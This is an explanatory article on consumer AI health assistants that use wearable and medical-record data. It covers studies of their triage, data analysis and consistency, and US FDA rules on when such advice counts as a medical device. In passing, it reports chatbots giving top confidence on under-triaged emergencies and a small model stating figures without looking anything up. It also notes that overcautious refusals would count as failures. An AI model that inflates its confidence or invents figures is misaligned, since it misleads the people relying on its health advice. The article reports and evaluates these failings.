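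Users can also miss useful information in a model's reply. In one example, ChatGPT received only the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It began with self-care advice, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911 and explained several common causes. It asked sensible questions only at the end, so a dizzy person would have had to read through everything else to find them.

These scores are probably rougher than they look. GPT-5.5 helped build the cases and classified every model's answers, although human reviewers checked samples of its classifications. The researchers limited answers to 300 tokens, or about 225 words, which may have cut off some questions at the end. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a direct question in 37% of the free-text answers in their study. So models do ask questions, but often after giving a recommendation.

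A connected health record can reduce how much relevant information the model misses, because the 52-year-old doesn't have to remember to mention high blood pressure. But neither the clinic's records nor the watch's data include the fact that they felt faint on the stairs this morning, which could make the situation urgent.

Users also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to tell good advice from bad. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected a confidence rating with each recommendation. The chatbots gave the highest rating in 95.6% of 1,665 cases, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

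### How well do models answer questions about wearable data?

Months of heart rate readings are too much for a language model to process at once, and models still reason poorly over long series of numbers. Developers therefore have the model write code or call separate programs to do the calculations.

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a research system that divides the work further, among three agents that each run on a language model. A data science agent analyzes wearable data and records, a domain expert agent interprets the results using medical knowledge, and a health coach agent discusses goals and habits with the user. An orchestrator selects the agents needed for each question. If the 52-year-old asked whether the irregular readings were becoming more frequent and what to do about them, the data science agent could compare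 the weeks, the domain expert could take the high blood pressure into account, and the coach could ask about sleep and alcohol.

Heydari and colleagues evaluated the system on ten tasks, using more than 7,000 ratings and about 1,100 hours of human work. Data scientists graded its analysis plans, and software engineers graded its code. Five physicians rated how it interpreted wearable data and lab results for 30 user profiles, while ordinary users and health coaches judged whole conversations. The researchers report an advantage for each specialized agent. None of the ten tasks involved following people over time to see whether the advice improved their health. The system also used Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old.

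Tests with a single correct number are easier to interpret. In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) replayed public wearable data to 22 language models and asked questions such as what a person's average heart rate was on their most active day. An answer counted only if it was within about 2% of the true value and the model had run a query or calculation. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-5 mini 76%. In 47% of cases, the smallest model stated a number without looking anything up.

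In the same researchers' five-step conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 98% of the individual steps, but only 37% of its conversations passed every check. Most of the failures must have come from a second check, on whether the system had sent each request to the right internal agent. A user might never notice such an error. Liu and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to errors that add up over a conversation, but that cannot be the main reason, because at a 98% success rate no more than about one conversation in eight could contain a failed step.

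The models did much worse when they had to say how a person felt. Liu and colleagues had them summarize someone's stress, fatigue and readiness from wearable data alone, then compared the summaries with what the person had reported. The best model scored 46%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored under 15%. An assistant could calculate a person's average heart rate correctly but misjudge whether they were stressed.

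Predictions about a new user are especially unreliable. In *SePA*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) trained conventional statistical models on data from 28 student athletes to forecast stress, soreness and injury risk, and passed the forecasts to a chatbot. For athletes whose data was not used in training, the forecasts of stress and injury risk were less accurate than always guessing the group average. They became useful only after an athlete supplied a couple of weeks of personal ratings.

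### Does a language model improve unprompted alerts?

VitalAgent (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) is a research system that answers questions and sends unprompted alerts. Its language model chooses from 29 tools for tasks such as measuring heart rate or checking signal quality, but never receives the raw signal. The system correctly answered 86.0% of questions about a single short stretch of data, compared with 54.5% for the best rival system. On questions that covered a longer period, its accuracy fell to 55.7%, compared with 30.0% for the best rival. One of its most common failures was in identifying the highest heart rate in a recording.

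These results do not show that the language model was necessary. The practice and test questions used the same templates, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program with fixed rules for choosing tools might have done about as well. They also warn that the results do not show how the system would handle questions in users' own words.

The language model plays a smaller part in the alerts. A separate model trained on ECG recordings first checks each 10-second stretch for atrial fibrillation. Fixed rules about the spacing of heartbeats can provide a second check. The system triggers an alert if it detects atrial fibrillation in three stretches in a row. The language model is used only after this screening, when it reads a summary, consults medical guidelines if needed and judges how urgent the situation is. It can make an alert more urgent but cannot cancel one.

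Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 90.2 hours of recordings from 69 people, which contained 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation:

| | Episodes that met the alert criteria | Episodes with a new alert | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG model alone | 33 | 12 | 0.21 |
| ECG model and heartbeat rules | 35 | 12 | 3.39 |
| Both, plus the language model | 35 | 15 | 3.87 |

The number of new alerts makes the system look worse than it was. With the ECG model alone, 21 episodes got no new alert because an earlier one was still open, and 11 others were too short to meet the 30-second requirement. False alerts are the bigger problem. Even the ECG model alone would produce about five a day if someone wore the device around the clock, so most people without atrial fibrillation would soon ignore the alerts.

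Zhu and colleagues found no clear net benefit from the language model. It added alerts for three more episodes but also increased the number of false alerts. This is partly because the design did not let the model cancel alerts, so it could not filter out false ones. A language model with access to medical records might be most useful for filtering out false alerts, for example by recognizing that a cardiologist has already investigated the same irregular rhythm. The experiment did not test this.

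Fixed rules do save money. In Liu and colleagues' system, running the language model only when a simple statistical trigger fired used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens than running it on a schedule. With the trigger, two of the four models tested also detected more of the artificial anomalies, while the other two detected fewer.

VitalAgent is still far from a consumer product. The researchers tested its alerts on ECG recordings, not the optical pulse readings that most watches use for background checks. The alert rules do not adapt to the individual, and the researchers did not try the system on patients or ask clinicians to use it. In a final check on 11 other recordings, it produced three unmatched alerts while a simpler method produced one, so it missed the researchers' target.

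### Do repeated questions get the same answer?

A user normally asks a question once and acts on the reply, so a model that is right on average can still give that person a bad answer. Xiao and colleagues asked each of their 150 questions twice, in separate conversations about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89.3% and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. ChatGPT's answers to the other nine questions differed in a way that mattered. Unannounced product updates may have caused some of the differences, but a user would face those too.

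A model's advice can be consistent and still be poor. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within a day or two in 28 of 32 asthma responses, which was not urgent enough. Its advice on ketoacidosis with lab results varied more. It sent the patient to the emergency department in 11 of 16 responses and advised waiting in the other five. The lab values were identical, and only the patient's race and sex, the comments from others and the barriers to care differed. The researchers ran each version once, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from those details and how much from chance.

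Xiao and colleagues typed in their questions without connecting any personal data. An assistant connected to watch data could also give different answers because it retrieved different readings each time. If it retrieved the past week's readings on Monday and the past three months' on Tuesday, the 52-year-old could get two different answers about the same pulse. A useful test would repeat the question many times on the same data and record both the advice and the readings it was based on.

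### What do benchmark scores leave out?

The best-known benchmark for health conversations is OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains about 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 physician-written criteria for judging the replies. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model had outperformed GPT-5.5 on a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, but the announcement included no scores. OpenAI also had physicians test the Health feature with connected data before release. That is closer to what users do, but the announcement didn't include those results either.

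High scores on HealthBench do not show that a model handles a person's own data well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, point out that the benchmark does not cover personalization based on a user's long-term data or the steps an agent takes to retrieve that data. Their alternative, RubricsTree, grades replies using a set of more than 100 yes-or-no checks. Experts developed the checks from 4,000 real user questions, and software selects the ones that apply to each reply. A check might test whether the reply used the right blood pressure reading or told the user to seek emergency care.

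The researchers also tested the automated judges. They removed some of a user's data or replaced it with plausible but wrong values, had the health agent answer again, and checked whether the score fell. An older automated judge, which gave each reply an overall rating, lowered the score in only 23% to 36% of cases with missing data. On average, it scored the answers written without the data higher. RubricsTree lowered the score in 67% to 89% of those cases and in at least 97% of cases with wrong values.

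This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on automated scores. An answer that ignores a person's records may read more smoothly and contain fewer specific statements to criticize, and an automated judge that gives such answers higher scores could push developers toward worse products. Zhang and colleagues say that RubricsTree may fail to select a rare but important safety check, and only one of the six experts who evaluated it was an experienced physician.

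The researchers also gave Gemini and GPT-5.4 models the RubricsTree checks as instructions and let them revise their answers using its feedback, which raised their HealthBench scores by 19% to 66% relative to the original. The answers may have improved, but a developer that quotes a score should also disclose the instructions behind it, because users may not get the same setup.

Suppose the 52-year-old asks whether their blood pressure treatment is working. Benchmarks normally treat the medication list in the question as accurate, but this person's record may still list the tablets they stopped taking, and their latest blood pressure reading may be at a clinic they never connected to the assistant. A fluent reply that the treatment seems to be working could score well and still falsely reassure them. To catch this, a test would have to include outdated and incomplete records and reward the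 model for asking whether the person still takes the tablets.

Benchmarks also don't measure some of the benefits. One early user told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline to share with a physical therapist. Nine people who used Liu and colleagues' system for two months rated it between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5 on various measures, and some said its reports had led them to revisit sleep data they had been ignoring. They were less likely to say it was more accurate than the tools they had used before. OpenAI chose its user's story for a product launch, and the nine volunteers had no comparison group, so neither account shows whether anyone's health improved.

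## When does US law treat health advice as a medical device?

In the United States, a company can release a chatbot without first proving that its health advice works, unless the chatbot is a medical device. Device makers generally have to register with the FDA, follow its quality rules and report serious problems. Most moderate-risk devices also need FDA clearance before they go on sale, and the riskiest need FDA approval, which requires a stricter review. Device status can also affect whether an injured user can sue.

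Under US law, software that gives health advice is a medical device if it meets the statute's definition of a device and Congress has not excluded that kind of software. Even then, the FDA may have chosen not to regulate it.

### The definition and the exclusion for healthy living

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its intended use. The definition covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as well as those meant to affect the structure or any function of the body. The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so some of a chatbot's functions can be devices while others are not.

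Read literally, the definition could cover a sleep tracker, because sleep is a function of the body. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.

If an assistant sees that the 52-year-old has been sleeping badly and suggests an earlier bedtime, that advice falls within the exclusion. If it suggests less salt because they have high blood pressure, the advice relates to a disease and the exclusion no longer applies. The FDA normally uses enforcement discretion for this kind of coaching, meaning that it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) makes the same distinction between software that Congress excluded and software for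 which the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements. The difference matters to a company because the FDA can change its enforcement policy by revising a document, while removing an exclusion takes an act of Congress.

### Decision support for doctors and for patients

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease in a particular patient. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria:

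1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

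The FDA treats a consumer health assistant's recommendations as a device function because its users are not health care professionals (HCPs). Under the agency's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated January 29, 2026, software functions that provide "recommendations to patients or caregivers – not HCPs – meet the definition of a device".

Read alone, the FDA's statement sounds broader than the statute. Software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is a device only if it also meets the general definition. A suggestion to go to bed earlier doesn't meet that definition, but the recommendations the FDA is discussing do, because they concern preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA adds that it supports wider patient access to such software and will keep applying its existing policies, some of which provide for enforcement discretion.

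A cardiologist can therefore get a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation from software that the FDA has never reviewed, but showing the same list to the patient makes it a device function. The distinction exists because the exclusion depends on a trained person checking the recommendation. The FDA worries that even professionals may trust an automated suggestion too much when they are short of time. The 52-year-old is much less likely to spot a bad recommendation, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its advice is right.

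### Why repeated watch readings count as a pattern

A health assistant that interprets watch data usually falls outside the exclusion for a second reason, which is that it analyzes a pattern. The FDA interprets "pattern" to mean "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal. Excluded software may analyze a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, which is medical information, but not the readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which are a pattern. Several weeks of pulse readings from a watch look much more like the monitor's readings than the laboratory result.

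One of the FDA's examples is close to the 52-year-old's case. Software that diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive intervals between heartbeats, recorded by a Holter monitor (a portable ECG recorder), performs a device function. This is true even if the software only identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing, so cautious wording does not change the classification.

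This matters even though a consumer assistant has already failed the test, because it blocks a workaround. If the 52-year-old asked for a page to take to the doctor, the company could argue that the recommendations on it were for a professional. The page would still fall outside the exclusion if the assistant had analyzed weeks of pulse readings to write them. An assistant that only passed on the readings would be less likely to count as a device, since the FDA does not treat software that only stores, transfers or displays such data as one.

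The boundary is less clear for simple daily figures. The FDA accepts that single measurements and continuous sampling lie on a continuum. It allows excluded software to use a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options to a doctor. But it calls it a device function when software uses daily heart rate, blood pressure or other wearable data to predict whether a heart failure patient will be hospitalized. The FDA's reason is that the output is specific and urgent, and the FDA does not mention a pattern. One value a day may therefore not be enough to make a pattern, but a check for irregular heartbeats needs many more values.

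Companies might also argue that a fitness watch does not produce the right kind of signal, because the FDA's description of a measuring system refers to a medical purpose. The FDA rejects the equivalent argument for images. It treats a picture taken for another reason as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose. The FDA has not said the same about signals, so companies can still make the argument, though it is hard to see why the FDA would treat a pulse differently from a photograph.

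### What the 2026 wellness policy allows

The FDA's other main policy covers general wellness products, which are low-risk products for healthy living. Under *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, the agency does not intend to examine whether such a product is a device or, if it is, whether it meets the device requirements.

The January revision lets more wearables qualify. A product that uses a noninvasive sensor to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation can now do so if the maker intends the figures only for wellness. It can show trends and compare readings with the user's baseline. Values that resemble those doctors use need to be validated, which the manufacturer can do with its own tests.

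A product loses this protection if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, prompt specific clinical action or guide treatment. However, it may mention a disease to describe a well-accepted link between a healthy habit and that disease, for example by noting that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. *Refresh on General Wellness*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), states this exception more clearly than the policy does.

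The policy also allows a notification that an evaluation by a health care professional may be helpful, when readings fall outside a range suitable for wellness use. The notification must meet four conditions:

- It does not name a specific disease or medical condition.
- It does not describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- It does not include clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
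- It does not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease or condition.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not specifically address products that use AI. The conditions are easier to apply to a watch that sends a few fixed messages, which a lawyer can check in advance, than to a language model that writes a new message each time.

### Five ways to tell someone about an irregular pulse

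Small changes in wording can change the legal result. Here are five things an assistant might tell the 52-year-old, based on the same watch readings and medical record:

| What the assistant tells the user | Meets the four conditions? | Is this a device function? |
|---|---|---|
| Your readings are outside your usual range, and it may help to see a professional | Yes | Arguable, but the FDA would probably leave it alone |
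| Your pulse is abnormal, and it may help to see a professional | No | Arguable |
| You may have atrial fibrillation | No | Clearly yes |
| This is your risk of stroke, and you should consider a blood thinner | No | Clearly yes |
| The same stroke risk and drug suggestion, given only when the user asks | No, if they apply to answers at all | Probably yes, but arguable |

The message about the usual range is the safest because it names no disease and leaves the next step to the user. Sending it every week to help the 52-year-old keep track of a heart problem could still cause regulatory trouble, since that would be ongoing monitoring of a condition. The method of analysis also matters. Comparing someone's average heart rate with their own baseline is an ordinary wellness function, but searching for irregular beats is much closer to the Holter example, and the FDA tells companies to consider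 whether it already regulates products of the same type. A company that built a detector for irregular rhythms would be taking a risk even if the message to users was vague.

Calling the pulse "abnormal" clearly breaks one of the conditions. That alone doesn't make the function a device, because the FDA would still have to show a medical purpose. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), a blog post on FDA law, notes that wearables have warned users about high and low heart rates for years without FDA oversight. But those warnings depend on limits that the user sets. An assistant that labels a pulse abnormal without a user-set limit is making more of a medical judgment.

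The message about atrial fibrillation is much easier to classify. It names a disease based on one person's data, and the FDA's guidance for both doctors' software and mobile apps lists detecting atrial fibrillation in ECG recordings as a device function. Writing "may have" instead of "have" doesn't change the classification.

If the assistant also gives a stroke risk and suggests a drug, it is even more clearly a device, because its output is a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided a health professional considers the result. It would enforce them if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. This leniency does not extend to the 52-year-old's assistant, because the risk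 figure goes straight to the patient and depends partly on weeks of pulse data.

If the assistant gives the same answer only because the 52-year-old asked, a company could say that the wellness policy's conditions do not apply, since they are about notifications. But the policy's broader ban on treatment guidance covers a product's functions in general, and the statute makes no exception for answers to questions. A blood pressure monitor, for example, is a device even though it takes a reading only when someone presses the button.

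A company's best argument is that the user, not the company, chose the medical purpose. This is fairly convincing for a general chatbot that someone happens to ask about a symptom, but less so for ChatGPT's Health feature or Copilot Health, which their makers built to read medical records and promote for health questions. The company would have a better case if it had trained the model to avoid suggesting drugs and it suggested one once anyway than if the model suggested them routinely. The FDA has not explained how often a model has to give a certain kind of answer before that answer counts as part of its design.

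### How far the older policy on symptom checkers covers a chatbot

The FDA has had a policy on health apps since 2013. The current version, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), sorts software functions into three groups: those that are not devices, those that may be devices but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to regulate them, and those it regulates.

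Much of what health assistants do falls into the first two groups. Software that helps patients organize their records or think of questions for their doctor is not a device. The FDA uses enforcement discretion for software that shows trends in vital signs, gives information about drug interactions or coaches people with high blood pressure on diet and exercise. It does the same for two kinds of symptom checker. One kind uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to give a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional. The other uses a questionnaire to recommend the right type of health care facility.

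This could protect a lot of triage advice. If the 52-year-old types that they felt faint on the stairs, and the assistant asks questions and recommends the emergency department, it is doing roughly what the FDA described. A list of possible causes could also qualify, even if it included atrial fibrillation.

An assistant that uses personal data is less comparable to a traditional symptom checker. A symptom checker asks fixed questions, and its developers can review every path through them. A language model can take in a diagnosis from 2019, last month's lab results and weeks of pulse readings, then reach a conclusion that nobody has reviewed. The FDA regulates software that analyzes a patient's data and gives that patient a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation. FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online tool for developers, makes a similar distinction. The agency tolerates coaching that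 doesn't suggest treatment, but is likely to regulate individual analysis that produces specific medical outputs or directions.

A single conversation can cross the line into device functions several times. The assistant might explain what atrial fibrillation is, list possible causes of faintness, conclude that the pulse readings point to atrial fibrillation and suggest a drug. The explanation is patient education, and the list resembles a symptom checker. Drawing that conclusion from the readings and suggesting the drug are device functions. Developers are meant to answer the online tool's questions separately for each function, but a chatbot has no fixed list of functions.

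The policy's age is also a problem. In January the FDA promised to add examples to its existing policies as decision support for patients develops. Until it does, companies have to compare their chatbots with checklists and questionnaires, and they have an incentive to judge them similar.

### Cleared alerts and uncleared chatbots

A company that wants its product to name a disease can ask the FDA for permission. Apple did this for its hypertension notification, and the FDA has also authorized irregular rhythm notifications on Apple and Fitbit watches. To get clearance, a company generally has to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market.

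Each of these features performs one task for a defined group of users. Apple tested its hypertension notification for that task, so a doctor can find out how many cases it misses. Those limits and test results don't apply to a chatbot that reads data from the same watch. The 52-year-old's existing diagnosis excludes them from the notification's intended users, but they can still ask a chatbot whether their pulse data show signs of high blood pressure.

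An assistant takes on less legal risk by explaining the result of an FDA-cleared feature than by producing its own. If a smartwatch has already sent an irregular rhythm notification, the assistant can explain what it means and suggest questions for a doctor, which is close to patient education. But if the watch has sent no notification and the assistant itself detects atrial fibrillation in the pulse readings, the watch's clearance does not cover that detection.

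US law can also treat reassurance as a medical device. If the watch sends a notification and the assistant replies that the cause is probably a loose strap, the assistant has drawn a conclusion about whether this person has a disease. That could be more dangerous than a false alarm because it overrides a feature that the FDA has reviewed.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

Some products contain both kinds of feature. According to nextpit, the WHOOP MG wristband had an FDA-cleared ECG function for detecting atrial fibrillation and a blood pressure feature, Blood Pressure Insights, that the FDA had not cleared. Blood Pressure Insights gave users a daily estimate of their upper and lower blood pressure, and WHOOP said it was for wellness.

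The FDA disagreed and, in a warning letter of July 14, 2025 (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2025), called the feature an unauthorized medical device. It argued mainly that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high and low blood pressure, whatever the company says about the feature's purpose. It had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosing hypertension. It also cited WHOOP's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights" and a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to show a target range.

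The FDA also argued that the feature was not low risk. A person with hypertension might get falsely low readings and believe their blood pressure was normal. If a doctor then measured a high value, both might attribute it to nerves at the clinic, and the person could go without treatment.

WHOOP kept the feature on sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Gonzalez and colleagues argued that the FDA had abandoned its long practice of judging products by their makers' claims. They wrote that heart rate and oxygen saturation are also associated with disease, but the FDA lets companies sell monitors for both as wellness products. This is a strong objection to the word "inherently", under which almost any body measurement could count as a diagnosis. Blood pressure is still harder to treat as a wellness measurement than heart rate,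 because doctors define hypertension by the number WHOOP was estimating.

In January 2026, the FDA changed its position. One of the new examples in its wellness policy is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which qualifies if the company has validated the blood pressure values and does not suggest a medical use. On June 17, the agency closed the case with a short letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), stating that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified feature. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that WHOOP had changed the boundaries on the dial so that they would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically.

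The outcome was a clear commercial win for WHOOP but a narrow legal one. The FDA did not concede that the feature had never been a device, and its letter applies only to the modified version of this product.

A health assistant could undo the compromise by supplying the diagnosis that the device leaves out. Suppose WHOOP's band estimates someone's blood pressure at 138 over 86 and, in keeping with the wellness policy, does not interpret it as a sign of disease. If a chatbot can read that number, the user can ask what it means, and the chatbot may reply that it is stage 1 hypertension. The user then has a diagnosis based on a wellness estimate, with the measurement and the diagnosis coming from different companies.

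### Does a disclaimer settle the question?

Under the regulation on intended use, the FDA can consider what a company says, how it designed the product and the circumstances of its distribution, as the agency explained to WHOOP. A company therefore cannot avoid device law just by adding a sentence to its website, and the "not for diagnosis" statements from OpenAI and Microsoft do not settle whether their products are medical devices.

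WHOOP also had disclaimers, but the FDA concluded that they could not outweigh a design whose purpose was to estimate blood pressure. It added that some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA's later change of policy does not show that the disclaimers were sufficient, because the agency closed the case only after WHOOP had modified both the feature and its labeling.

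A disclaimer can be useful evidence that a product is not a medical device, if the product behaves accordingly. The FDA's wellness policy gives the example of a wearable that measures lactate and hemoglobin in elite athletes. Its label limits it to exercise and says it is not for diagnosis, and nothing the product does contradicts the label. The FDA accepts it as a wellness product if the values are valid. A chatbot's disclaimer can be useful in the same way, but if the chatbot regularly tells people which disease their data suggest and which drug to consider, the disclaimer does not accurately describe the product.

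Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the January changes, seemed to offer companies a simpler rule when he said that software "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation. That rule fits a chatbot that explains what atrial fibrillation is. But almost any medical advice, including a diagnosis, is information in the everyday sense. If "information" includes a conclusion about the 52-year-old's pulse, the rule would conflict with the FDA's guidance, which treats patient-specific recommendations to patients as device functions.

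The remark is better evidence of how the FDA planned to use its resources than of what the law means. A company might reasonably have concluded that a warning letter was unlikely soon. Building a product on that conclusion would be unwise, because a commissioner's remark cannot change the statute and Makary no longer runs the agency.

### Has the FDA loosened the rules too much?

Supporters of lighter regulation argue that it gets useful products to people sooner. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, responded to a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) had published in August. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment. It also asked the agency not to use the word "device" for software that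 falls outside the statutory definition.

Few people would object to that request, but it does little to resolve the dispute over which functions fall outside the definition of a medical device. The FDA interprets that definition to include recommendations to patients about treating a disease.

The better argument for the January policy is that the old one could discourage useful messages. A company that feared device regulation had a reason to show an unusual reading without comment. Now it can add that a doctor's evaluation may be helpful. For a condition such as hypertension, which often has no symptoms and is easy to check with a cuff, that suggestion could do real good with little downside.

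The strongest argument against the policy comes from the FDA's own 2025 letter to WHOOP, which described how false reassurance could lead to a stroke or heart attack. That danger remained when the agency changed its policy six months later. The new requirement to validate blood pressure values partly addresses this danger, but a company can rely on its own tests, and outsiders may never check them because the FDA does not intend to examine the product. The agency also does not intend to enforce the duty to report injuries and malfunctions for wellness products, so it might be slow to find out if a feature wrongly reassured thousands of people.

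The policy also gives developers a reason to keep messages vague. An assistant needs FDA authorization to tell the 52-year-old that they may have atrial fibrillation, but it needs no review to tell them that their readings are unusual. The vaguer message is less likely to frighten a healthy person, but it is also easier to ignore. The FDA's policy cites no evidence about how many people who receive it then see a doctor.

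## How might the FDA test and monitor assistants built on generative AI?

A company that wants its assistant to tell the 52-year-old they may have atrial fibrillation has to convince the FDA that the assistant does this well. The agency has not decided what evidence would convince it. It has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but most don't use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, according to MedTech Dive. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked the public 26 questions.

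### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Apple's hypertension notification does only one job, so Apple could check it against cuff readings and count the errors. The results remain useful as long as the software stays the same and its users resemble the people in the study.

A health assistant accepts any question, along with whatever records the user has connected. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such a product can give different answers to similar prompts, and its behavior can change when the maker updates the model, the instructions or how the software retrieves data. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

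Suppose a company tests its assistant on 3,000 randomly chosen health questions and finds no dangerous answers. If 1 in 1,000 answers were dangerous, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the company could be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this applies only to the mix of questions it sampled. The 3,000 might not include any from someone who feels faint and has weeks of irregular pulse readings.

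The result also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT's Health feature since January, so a test from the start of the year would have been out of date by the summer.

One solution is to limit what the language model controls. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The company can test the protocol in the usual way, but this approach wouldn't work for an assistant whose appeal is that people can ask it anything.

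### The two axes of risk

The FDA is considering rating each function of a product on two scales. The first measures how much the function does by itself, and the second measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. At the low end of the first scale, functions only give information, such as a risk score for a future heart problem. Functions at the next level direct the user toward an action, such as going to the emergency department. Functions at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the highest level act alone.

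Innolitics reports several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Software that on its own prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

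The FDA has not placed a watch-based heart warning on the grid, but its examples suggest roughly these positions for the 52-year-old's assistant:

| What the assistant does | How much it does by itself | Possible harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says the readings suggest atrial fibrillation | Informs, close to directing | Moderate: worry and an unneeded test |
| Tells the user to get an ECG this week | Directs | Moderate: much the same |
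| Says the readings look harmless | Informs | Severe: a stroke that treatment could have prevented |
| Books an ECG after a clinician agrees | Acts under supervision | Limited: a wasted appointment |
| Books an ECG without asking anyone | Acts alone | Usually limited, but severe if it delays urgent care |

Booking the test moves the assistant far along the first scale but usually not far up the second, because an ECG is quick and harmless. The exception is a user who needs help sooner. If the 52-year-old felt faint this morning and the assistant books an ECG for three weeks from now, they may think someone is already dealing with the problem.

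The reassuring message could do the most harm, but a company that judged risk mainly by how independently its software acts would overlook it, because the message ranks low on that scale.

The FDA may also lack authority over the booking. Hall Render points out that some care coordination may not be a device function, even when an agent does it. So the FDA might regulate the decision that the 52-year-old needs an ECG but not the scheduling, although the user would experience both as a single step.

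Wording matters less on this grid than under the January wellness policy, where leaving out the name of a disease can help keep a message outside device regulation. Hall Render explains that the FDA may consider an output more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency would also look at how a conversation is likely to develop. For example, the 52-year-old might first ask what atrial fibrillation is and, ten messages later, ask whether to take aspirin.

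The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognize a wrong answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has a related concern about software that processes signals, whoever uses it. The 52-year-old could not check a claim about the spacing of their heartbeats, and neither could a cardiologist who saw only the assistant's summary.

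### An exam, then supervised practice

Doctors, like AI assistants, meet more situations than any exam could cover, so medical training tests a range of skills and then has trainees practice under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative AI. The agency would evaluate the finished product rather than the foundation model, the general-purpose model it is built on. This is the right target for a health assistant, because its advice depends partly on which of the user's records the software retrieves.

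The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running the product through large numbers of test cases without real patients. Innolitics lists ten skills that the FDA might want to test. The right-hand column below applies them to the 52-year-old:

| Skill | What a test could check |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | The user mentions feeling faint halfway through a chat about sleep |
| Staying within its role | The user presses it to prescribe a blood thinner |
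| Expressing uncertainty | The readings fit both atrial fibrillation and harmless extra beats |
| Clinical knowledge | It knows which drugs are unsafe with the user's other medication |
| Gathering information | It asks whether the user still takes the blood pressure tablets |
| Working with numbers | It spots an implausible heart rate caused by a loose strap |
| Communication | A user with little medical knowledge understands what to do next |
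| Consistency | It gives the same advice when the user rewords the question |
| Performance across groups | It does equally well with different dialects and literacy levels |
| Acting as an agent | It notices that a booking failed and asks before doing anything irreversible |

An assistant could not pass the FDA's tests by being overly cautious, because the FDA would count refusing too many reasonable questions as a failure and sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

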